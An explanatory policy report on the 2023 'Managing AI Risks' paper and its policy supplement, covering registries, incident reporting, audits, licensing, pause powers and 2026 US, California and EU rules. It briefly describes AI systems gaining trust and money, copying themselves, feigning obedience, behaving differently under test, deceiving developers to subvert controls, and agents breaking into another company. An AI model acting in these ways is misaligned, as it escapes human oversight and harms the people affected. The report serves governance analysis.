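# The policy supplement to "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" (2023)

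## What the supplement is and who stood behind it

On 24 October 2023, 24 academics and policy experts released *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which they described as a "short consensus paper", and a separate policy supplement. The first three authors, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Their co-authors include the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Most of the rest are machine-learning researchers, with a few scholars of law and government, and they work in Canada, China, the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany.

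The documents came out eight days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration at the summit, held on 1 and 2 November, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. Governments had little AI law in place at that point. TIME reported that the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, the White House had voluntary promises from 15 developers, and only China had rules for chatbots in force. Russell told the magazine that governments now accepted the risks as real and were asking AI researchers what to do. He described the new statement as an answer.

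The paper's authors revised it in November 2023, and on 20 May 2024 Science published a reworked version, retitled "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". The supplement belongs with the original October 2023 version.

### The October paper and its one-third call

The October paper opens with the pace of AI progress. In 2019, the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, AI systems could write software, and AI companies had the cash to scale up their largest training runs another 100 to 1,000 times. The paper concluded that AI might outperform people across many critical domains within that decade or the next. It expected present harms such as misinformation and discrimination to grow and criminals to gain new tools, but its gravest concern was loss of control. Companies were building autonomous AI, systems that plan and act in the world to pursue goals,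 and nobody knew how to align such systems reliably with complex human values. A system with bad goals might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and exploit flaws it had planted in software. People could also lose control without any scheming by AI, if firms and armies under competitive pressure handed decisions to it because human checking cost too much. The most extreme outcome the paper considered was human extinction. It called for more safety research and for government oversight that would be strictest for the few most powerful systems and exempt small, predictable models.

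The authors said that major tech companies and public funders should spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, a share they called "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

Calling a one-third share for safety "comparable" to spending on capabilities is generous. A company with $3 billion for AI research and development could meet the demand by spending $1 billion on safety and $2 billion on making systems more capable. The words "at least" allow an even split but do not require one. Hemmadi (2023) reports in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* that Bengio and Hinton, the paper's two best-known authors, had previously argued for a ratio of safety to capabilities spending as high as one to one, twice the minimum in the paper.

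The sum also assumes that every dollar is plainly one kind or the other. Bengio and colleagues gave no accounting rule. They listed the research they had in mind:

- overseeing systems that can exploit weaknesses in testing
- making behaviour robust in unfamiliar situations
- understanding how models reach their outputs
- detecting hazardous capabilities earlier
- preparing for failures so far seen only in theoretical models, such as an AI that feigns obedience

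Work on robustness makes for a better product too, and a company could book a good deal of ordinary engineering under that heading.

A second statement that autumn used the same fraction. Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley Park in England and asked leading developers and governments for at least one-third, this time for safety or governance research, according to Concordia AI. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened that meeting and also co-wrote the October paper, so the two statements are hardly independent support for the figure. Press reports attribute the one-third call to the paper, but it is unknown whether the supplement repeated it.

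### What is known of the supplement's text

A search for the supplement found no copy, though one may well still exist, so this report cannot describe its title page or give its length, outline or list of authors. There is no doubt that the supplement existed, because the launch page of Bengio and colleagues linked to a "Policy supplement" beside the paper, and Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage* reported that two dozen experts had released a short paper and a policy supplement. The proposals quoted in that article all appear in the paper, so they don't show what the supplement contained.

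The main source on the supplement is an article by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*. BetaKit reported that the supplement called for oversight and monitoring of "frontier AI models", and that its recommendations included whistleblower protections, licensing and a registry for AI systems, and powers for regulators to audit AI development and pause it if needed. BetaKit's two sentences on these measures are nearly all the information available about them.

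Three other scraps may come from the supplement, though none of them carries a label.

BetaKit also wrote that "the letter", its name for the paper, called on companies to adopt responsible scaling policies while they waited for regulation and said that such policies cannot replace government rules. A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published plan for tightening its safeguards as its models grow more capable. The October paper never uses the phrase. It calls for "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a stated safety measure if a stated capability appears, and does not say that these cannot replace regulation. The reporter may have paraphrased freely, but more likely, the passage came from the supplement and BetaKit credited it to the wrong document.

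In the Reuters article *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, Mukherjee (2023) quoted the paper as saying that governments should "mandate that companies are legally liable" for foreseeable and preventable harms from their frontier systems. The same demand appears in the published October text in different words: regulators should hold developers and owners "legally accountable". Mukherjee could have taken the quoted sentence from the supplement, a press release or an earlier draft.

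The last piece of evidence is a paragraph on the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The centre's page, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), quotes the paragraph without naming a source and then directs readers to the policy supplement for more, which suggests that the paragraph is the supplement's opening. It summarises "a recent short paper" by scientists and governance experts from several countries and lists the risks ahead, including rapid job displacement. The October paper mentions AI becoming cheaper than human workers, but it presents this as a reason why people might hand over control and does not include lost jobs among the harms. If the paragraph does open the supplement, then the supplement covered a slightly wider range of harms than the paper did.

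### Whom the definition covers

BetaKit also reports that the supplement defines frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" whose abilities could prove dangerous and which could put the public at severe risk. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Three months earlier, in July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues had defined the term in almost the same words in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but their definition required the dangerous capabilities to be sufficient to pose the severe risks. BetaKit may have left out that condition when paraphrasing. The October paper cites their work, and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, is an author of both.

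The October paper describes the frontier differently, as "a small number of most powerful AI systems" trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, which the authors expected to have the most hazardous and unpredictable capabilities. That description is based on rank and cost, while the supplement's reported definition is based on what a model might be able to do. The two would often cover the same models, but the supplement's definition would also cover a highly capable model that someone trains cheaply and that turns out to be good at, say, designing pathogens. A rule based on the size of the supercomputer would miss that model.

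The supplement's approach requires judgment. A regulator can check how much computing power a developer used, but saying that a model "could possess dangerous capabilities" is a forecast, and the developer and regulator may disagree about it in good faith. The word "could" helps the regulator in one respect, because a model can fall under the definition before anyone has demonstrated the danger.

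### Who wrote it

BetaKit attributes the supplement to "the signatories", all 24 of them. This is weak evidence that all 24 stood behind it, because the site treated the whole release as an open letter, and people who sign an open letter are taken to endorse every word. TIME and Reuters made the same mistake, but TIME ran a correction to say that the document was a paper, and Reuters refiled its story for the same reason. The Guardian's figure of 23 experts is more simply explained as a miscount than as a sign of a second author list, since the paper's title page has 24 names and TIME and BetaKit both counted 24.

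The paragraph on the Berkeley centre's website is weak evidence the other way. It calls the paper's authors "the experts" and describes what they urge, as an outsider would. But authors also write about themselves in the third person, especially in documents meant for officials.

Some of the 24 were better placed than others to write a policy document. Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, shared equal credit at the end of the author list and handled the paper's correspondence. Hadfield had co-written a proposal for a national registry of large AI models, which the October paper cites. Concordia AI noted that Lan Xue of Tsinghua University and Qiqi Gao of the East China University of Political Science and Law both sat on the Chinese science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Ashwin Acharya worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,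 a think tank whose notice, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, names him as an author of the paper but lists no role in the supplement. Any of these people, or someone outside the 24, could have drafted the supplement, and no statement of who did has come to light.

### How new the proposals were, and how independent their authors

TIME wrote that the paper's recommendations "do not break new ground". In its view, the authors were endorsing an existing consensus among policy researchers worried about extreme risks, and their proposals closely matched the most popular ones in a May survey of experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running AI newsletter, took a similar view in *AI #35*, calling the proposals solid, in line with most good incremental ones, and insufficient. Both were judging the paper, but their verdict probably applies to the supplement too, since the measures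 BetaKit reports from it largely overlap with the paper's.

TIME did not name the survey. The October paper cites the obvious candidate, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler, Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They sent 50 statements about what leading AI labs should do to 92 experts from the labs, universities and civil society, and 51 of them replied. On average, the respondents agreed with every statement. About 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test their models for dangerous capabilities and submit to third-party audits.

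Those numbers are striking, but they come from a small, hand-picked group that was asked what labs should do, which is a narrower question than what governments should require. An expert can think a lab should accept an outside audit without thinking the state should compel one. The survey is decent evidence that experts broadly agreed on audits and testing by May 2023, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on licences or orders to stop development.

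Russell told TIME that the authors wanted to offer clear thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". An unnamed co-author, commenting under a copy of Bengio and colleagues' launch page, claimed "no participation from industry". Russell's wording is more accurate. All 24 authors listed universities or research institutes as affiliations, but Pieter Abbeel, listed only under Berkeley, was also co-founder, president and chief scientist of the robotics company Covariant, according to TIME, and Hinton had left Google only in May 2023.

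Besides Abbeel, the declarations of interest in the 2024 Science version cover Jeff Clune, an adviser to Google DeepMind; Dawn Song, president of Oasis Labs; Trevor Darrell, a co-founder of Prompt AI; and Anca Dragan, who joined Google DeepMind after the authors wrote the manuscript. Not all of this counts against the claim made in October 2023, because Darrell was not yet an author, Dragan joined Google DeepMind later, and an interest declared in May 2024 may not have existed seven months earlier. The group still had some commercial ties, but no one in it was writing on behalf of a frontier developer.

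The supplement's ideas had closer links to industry than its author list did. It appears to have taken its definition of frontier AI almost word for word from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, both then at OpenAI, helped write.

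## Registration, reporting and audits

The October paper by Bengio and colleagues asked regulators to require model registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer usage. It also said regulators need access to advanced systems before deployment. According to BetaKit, the supplement recommends a registry, whistleblower protections and a power for regulators to audit AI development. No known press report says the supplement includes incident reporting or supercomputer monitoring, although BetaKit described its list as only "some" of the recommendations.

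The paper covers these measures in two sentences and does not explain how they would work. Those details have to come from the works it cites, the later Science version and the laws that followed.

### Registration

A registration rule requires developers to file information about their models with a public authority. The October paper cites *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), which argued that the public could not see who might be responsible for the benefits and risks of generative AI, and that governments should start by collecting basic information. Hadfield later developed a registry design with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues. Their paper, *AI Model Registries* (2024), proposed a central national database of frontier models that would hold both ordinary commercial details and safety-relevant information. Developers would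 have to file before releasing a model to the public.

A filing before release gives the authority time to ask questions, but it comes too late for a model that a company uses only internally or one that a thief copies during training. The *Science* version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), closed that gap by calling for key information on frontier systems and their data sets "throughout their life cycle".

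The scientists who met at Ditchley Park proposed a much broader registration requirement. Their statement of 31 October 2023, known as the IDAIS-Oxford statement after the International Dialogues on AI Safety, appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Six of the statement's 19 signatories had also co-written *Managing AI Risks*. The statement recommended mandatory registration for the "creation, sale or use" of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download and modify them, so the requirement could apply to thousands of people whom no authority could easily find.

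A regulator can use a registry to decide which models to inspect first and whom to call after an accident, but registration alone does not let it stop anything. The quality of the entries also depends on what the developer knows and how candidly it reports, which is one reason to pair a registry with audits.

Critics worry that a registry will turn into a permit system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points to China, which required internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to public generative AI services in 2023. In the institute's account, registration began as a light post-deployment requirement, but officials later withheld approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. Censorship explains part of that change, but a registry could become a permit system elsewhere too. If a company may not launch until an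 official accepts its filing, the official can block the launch by delaying. Making filings take effect on receipt would avoid this.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers hold much of the information a regulator needs. Incident reporting obliges them to share some of it when something goes wrong, by describing the event to an authority within a deadline. The authority can then warn other companies, look for a pattern or open an inquiry. The October paper cites the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, but such collections depend largely on events that are already public. A legal duty to report could also cover failures known only inside a company.

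The weak point of incident reporting is that the developer decides whether an incident has happened. Its staff must notice the event, work out that the model caused it and judge it serious enough to report, and at each step the company can conclude that nothing reportable occurred.

Whistleblower protection gives the regulator a second source of information inside a company. The law forbids employers from punishing employees who take evidence of danger to the authorities, and the regulator can then demand documents it would not have known to ask for. The October paper calls for this protection, as does the supplement, according to BetaKit. The IDAIS-Oxford statement does not mention it. But employees can report only what they see, and few can report on a sensitive project if the company keeps it to a small team.

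### Monitoring supercomputers

The October paper asks regulators to monitor supercomputer usage, and the IDAIS-Oxford statement asks governments to monitor large data centres. Neither specifies who should supply the data. If the data centre's owner supplies it, the regulator gains a check on the developer. Such monitoring can work before a model exists, because a cloud company can tell that a customer has kept tens of thousands of chips busy for three months, even if it cannot tell what the customer is training. The regulator can then ask why nobody has registered a model.

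The same chips can train a model or serve a finished one to customers, so total chip usage reveals little about how much computing goes to development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, recording each job's chip-hours, user, model and data, and publish how much goes to research on new capabilities. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, which would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They conclude that the basic method would not withstand that pressure, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power.

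Falling compute needs are a harder problem, because a government has to watch many more data centres if developers can train dangerous models on less hardware. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) raised this objection to a plan that would let developers publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that governments were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them.

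### Audits and kinds of access

The accounts from October 2023 describe different kinds of audit. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" called for regulators to test advanced systems before deployment for dangerous capabilities such as copying themselves, breaking into computers or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. BetaKit reported that the supplement would give regulators the power to audit AI development, which is broader than testing a finished product. The Guardian reported a call for independent auditors to have access to AI laboratories, and IBTimes UK printed the same item. The October paper contains no such call and mentions independent scrutiny only for companies' if-then commitments, so the newspapers may well have taken the item from the supplement.

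The *Science* version, published in May 2024, is far more specific. It says that regulators should require frontier developers to give external auditors on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access from the start of model development.

These terms are meant to improve on black-box access, the simplest form of access, in which the auditor sends prompts to the model and reads the answers. This can show that a model will explain how to culture a virus, but if the model refuses, the auditor cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to decline.

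Fine-tuning access helps auditors determine whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or only refuses to provide it. The auditor trains the model further on their own examples, which can remove the refusals, and then repeats the request. If a little training is enough to produce detailed and correct instructions, the model probably had most of the knowledge already, and anyone who stole the weights could extract it too.

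White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The auditor can then calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. This finds weaknesses in the safeguards much faster than guessing does. The auditor can also look for internal signs that the model treats tests differently from ordinary use, though the methods for doing this are still immature.

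An auditor who works on site can interview staff, read internal documents and check whether staff follow the company's published safety procedures. The IDAIS-Oxford statement called for auditors to evaluate developers' information security as well as their models, which they can't do just by querying a model. Working on site also lets auditors examine a model without its weights leaving the company's premises. If access begins early in development, the auditor can test intermediate versions and find a dangerous capability before the company starts using the model internally.

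Even with this access, audits cannot establish that a model is safe. The Science version acknowledges that tests can reveal dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", because a model may behave differently in a slightly different setting or after later improvements.

Another limit is that the public may not see the evidence behind an audit. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a high level of access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. That is a decent arrangement for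 a voluntary audit, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. A law could improve on it by requiring the company to give the full evidence to a regulator bound to secrecy. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, but this too depends on the company's consent.

### What California and the EU require

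Two sets of rules have made parts of this programme mandatory. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, describes both and quotes many of the provisions.

California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and face stricter duties. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models deployed in the EU, although the European AI Office can grant a waiver. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other means. Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

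The AI Act comes closer to registration. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will, and the Commission publishes a list of the models. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework and, normally every quarter, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

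The deadlines for reporting incidents differ:

| Event | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | no separate deadline |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | no separate deadline | 2 days |
| Theft of model weights | 15 days, if death or injury results | 5 days |
| Death | 15 days, if loss of control or a catastrophic risk caused it | 10 days |
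| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls | 15 days | no separate deadline |

California's law has a gap in its treatment of stolen weights. A thief might take months to do harm with a stolen model, and the authorities would want to know about the theft well before then. The European code requires a root-cause analysis, updates at least every four weeks while an incident is open, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

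SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers California employees who assess or manage risk. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general or federal authorities even if the company has broken no law. Other California employees are protected when they report a suspected violation. Engineers outside the risk team therefore have weaker protection if they report something dangerous but legal, although they may be the first to see it. In Europe, the code's signatories promise not to retaliate, and Kodama and Chen expected employees with contracts under EU law to gain enforceable protection in August 2026.

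California and Europe differ on outside audits. California requires a large developer to describe its approach to working with third parties, but not to hire any. The European code calls for independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Evaluators should have adequate access, which may include activations and versions with minimal guardrails, and the code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release. This is close to the white-box access in the Science version, but it generally comes near the end of development, and developers can limit it on security grounds.

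California's penalties are modest. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for counting as large. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote mentions only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

### Whom to cover

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a number of operations is easy to write into a statute, but that number is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic has confirmed that the count includes the reinforcement learning done after the first stage of training, so narrow accounting does not explain the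 low figure.

SB 53 avoids part of the problem because it covers a developer that has even one model above the threshold. Anthropic presumably qualifies through a larger model, since Kaplan wrote "most" rather than "all". Yet only some of the duties apply to the whole company. In the statutory text that Kodama and Chen quote, the whistleblower provision concerns a developer's "activities", while incident reports and the safety framework concern its "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold. If a smaller Claude model deceived its developers and disabled their controls, SB 53 would apparently not require a report.

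Since June, Anthropic has urged lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, a change it expects to affect it more than most other developers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, outside regulation. The Science version put the yearly gain in training efficiency at 2.5 times, a rate that would offset the tenfold cut in about two and a half years.

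Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for regulating developers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They begin with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that used the 10²⁶ threshold to identify models. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and extra computing time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also doubt that anyone can count training operations cleanly. A statute would have to specify whether the total includes generating artificial training data or repeating failed runs, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the limit.

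In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by another model-based measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Loss would reflect efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would have missed much of what made o1 better.

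Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to naming dangerous capabilities is relevant to the supplement, which reportedly defines frontier AI by what a model could do. If a law covers a company only when its model proves dangerous, the company has a reason not to test for danger. The word "could" in the supplement's definition weakens this incentive but does not remove it.

Their illustrative rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. It would address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as poor protection of algorithmic secrets or an insider's sabotage of safety systems. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide whether a modified or combined system counts as a new model, as they would with any registry of models. Instead of registering models, the developer would report regularly on new capabilities in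 anything it was training, storing or deploying, and between reports on any major decision likely to raise the risk substantially. They describe a trigger like SB 53's, based on having trained at least one large model, as a sensible intermediate step.

A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and banking regulators already have tests for common control, and so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. A small developer with a dangerous model is a more serious problem. If systems well behind the frontier become able to help design a bioweapon, a $1 billion threshold will miss their developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. Their approach is still the better fit for incident reports, whistleblower protection and security audits, which concern how a company behaves. It cannot replace a capability test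 for cheap models, and a regulator that wants to catch those models will first need some way to find them.

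## Licences, orders to halt, and liability

Registries and audits can show a regulator what a developer is building, but they don't give it the power to stop the work. In their October paper, Bengio and colleagues asked governments to be ready to license and pause the development of the most dangerous systems, and to hold developers legally accountable for harm. BetaKit reported that the supplement recommended licensing and a power to pause, but its article does not mention liability.

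### How a licence would work

A licensing rule requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it trains and sells a model, which it could otherwise do unless a law forbade it. Its drafters must decide what triggers the duty to apply, what the applicant must show, when the regulator may refuse, and when it may revoke the licence. The October paper covers only the first of these, and it does so loosely.

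Bengio and colleagues reserved licensing for "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as models that could circumvent human control. For hazardous models below that level, they proposed safety standards and legal accountability. They called on governments only to "be prepared to license" the most capable systems, which presumably means passing the law, hiring the staff and writing the criteria before such a system arrives. TIME left out the "be prepared" wording when it listed a licence requirement among the paper's recommendations.

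BetaKit's account of the supplement has no such condition either. It lists "AI systems licensing and registry" among the measures for overseeing frontier AI models. Taken literally, this might have required licences for the leading models of 2023, because the supplement reportedly defines that term broadly. The supplement may have gone further than the paper, but BetaKit fit the whole list into one sentence and could easily have left out "be prepared to".

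The October paper sets no test for licence applicants. In the November revision, Bengio and colleagues added that safety standards should require each company to prove that its own plans are acceptably safe. They wrote this about standards in general, but it is an obvious requirement for applicants. The 2024 version developed it into the safety case. Bengio and colleagues did not say what level of risk is acceptable or who should set it.

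A company seeking a licence to develop a model has no finished model to test, but it can offer its security arrangements, test results from smaller models and a forecast of what the new one will do. That forecast may be poor because, according to the October paper, developers discover some capabilities only during training or well after deployment. A company seeking a licence to deploy can submit the finished model for testing, but testing at that stage, like a registry filing made just before release, comes too late to prevent internal use or theft.

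The October paper discusses licensing only for development. Three months earlier, *Frontier AI Regulation* had raised the idea of licensing the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models, which treats a development licence as the more drastic step. BetaKit does not report which kind of licence the supplement called for.

Neither 2023 version of the paper specifies grounds for refusing a licence, a deadline for the decision or a right of appeal. They don't discuss revoking a licence either, though an order to pause would have much the same effect. The paper lists access controls and security "robust to state-level hackers" as separate requirements. A regulator could sensibly make both of them licence conditions and withdraw the licence from a developer that broke them.

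### The power to pause

The October paper and the reports of the supplement nearly agree on pausing AI development. The paper says governments must be prepared to pause development "in response to worrying capabilities", and BetaKit reported that the supplement called for regulators to be able to pause the development of AI systems "if needed". The main difference is that the paper again limits this power to exceptionally capable future systems.

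This proposal differs from the open letter of March 2023, which Bengio and Russell also signed. As TIME recalled, that letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The October paper ties a pause to evidence of danger and sets no fixed length. The pause would last "until adequate protections are ready", but the paper does not define "adequate".

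The policy supplement also leaves open whether a regulator should stop one developer or all of them. If one company tests its new model and finds that the model can design a pathogen, its closest rivals are probably a few months from the same result. An order against the first company alone would penalise it for testing and let the others overtake it, and every developer would learn to test less thoroughly. An order against every developer near that level would avoid this, but the regulator would need much more evidence about companies that have reported nothing.

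In November the authors widened "pause development" to "halt their development and deployment", and added a power to restrict the autonomy of AI systems in key societal roles. Covering deployment closes a gap, because a company that stops training can keep selling the model it has. Even an order to halt deployment would do little about a model whose weights are already public.

American proposals from 2026 fill in some of what the 2023 text left vague. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The bill would also require companies to have a kill switch, which matters because a shutdown order is of little use if the company can't carry it out quickly.

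According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential Anthropic draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Figures like these would give "worrying" a specific meaning and make it harder for an official to block a model over a minor complaint. But the regulator would still have to estimate the likelihood of harm that has not happened yet. Developers also have an obvious interest in a high threshold.

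### Whether licensing favours large firms

Some AI developers and commentators objected in 2023 that licensing would help large companies, because only they could afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument". He said the burden would fall only on companies building the largest and most capable models, and that the regulatory capture to worry about was companies persuading legislators to pass a weak law. Russell called the idea that large AI companies were cynically seeking regulation to shut out small ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants still open every year.

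Russell's comparison is funny but weak. The number of new cafes shows that small businesses can cope with cheap, standard permits whose terms they know in advance. A licence for an exceptionally capable AI system would look more like approval for a new drug or a reactor, and the October paper cites pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy as models of governance. Russell was also answering a charge about the motives of large companies, but licensing could favour them even if none of them had asked for it.

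Bengio's reply is better, but it depends on how large a training run must be to need a licence. For example, if a licence cost $10 million in tests, lawyers and security, it would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run but double the cost of a $10 million one. Bengio is right if only billion-dollar runs need a licence, since small developers would pay nothing, but the critics are right if $10 million runs need one too.

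The October paper also defines the systems to license by what they can do, so the threshold has to stay fixed even as the cost of reaching it falls. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain in training efficiency given in the Science version, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in five years. The threshold would by then cover the small developers whom Bengio meant to spare.

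A government could exempt small firms from licensing by raising the threshold as the frontier advances, or by covering only companies with very large research budgets, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. But some unlicensed developers could then build models the government had once thought dangerous enough to license. Bengio's reply holds only for the first few years of a licensing regime. After that, a government has to choose between burdening small firms and leaving some dangerous models unlicensed.

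### Licensing in practice in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that participation was formally voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims any licensing or pre-clearance requirement. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would have blocked the attempt.

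On 12 June the Commerce Department used an existing power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to such government vetting becoming "the long-term default".

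Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* does too, and adds that the administration reportedly finalised its "voluntary framework" in early August but declined to publish it.

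Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers rather than models, made the most detailed criticism in *What Should Be Done*, a late-June essay in Hyperdimensional. His main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Because there was no standard to meet, he expected officials to refuse every request for a general release. He also said that a developer recovers much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens the period when the model earns most.

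Ball was about to join OpenAI, whose newest model the government was holding back, and he had earlier worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. He disclosed both and wrote that the views were not OpenAI's. The conflict of interest is real, but his central point doesn't depend on it, since the framework remained secret even after officials had finished it. He agreed with the administration that something had to be done about catastrophic risk, and he did not oppose government action in itself.

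After listing the powers to license and halt, the November revision said that governments "should build these capacities now". Doing so might have prevented much of this, but by Ball's account Washington had not. Officials dismissed a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body, within days of the appointment, and the rest of its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. A government without testers or published criteria can still block a model, but it has no good way to decide when to allow one.

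These events also complicate the argument about large firms. The burden fell on two of the biggest developers, as Bengio had said it would. Organisations on the approved list for GPT-5.6 benefited because they could use a model that their competitors could not. Ball feared that restricted access would concentrate frontier AI among groups that already hold economic and political power, including the federal government.

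### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
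|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | developer needs approval | no binding federal safety standards | model must meet federal safety standards |
| Who tests | independent organisations | independent organisations | government evaluators inside the company |
| Limits on development | none reported | none reported | regulator may limit growth in capabilities |
| Liability | none reported | none reported | for models' unintended actions against third parties |

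Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. It would license the release of models, whereas the October paper called for governments to be prepared to license their development, an earlier stage. The bill would also cover more models, because it applies to advanced models now and the paper's proposal was only for exceptional future ones. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. That would at least give the practice the statutory basis it lacks.

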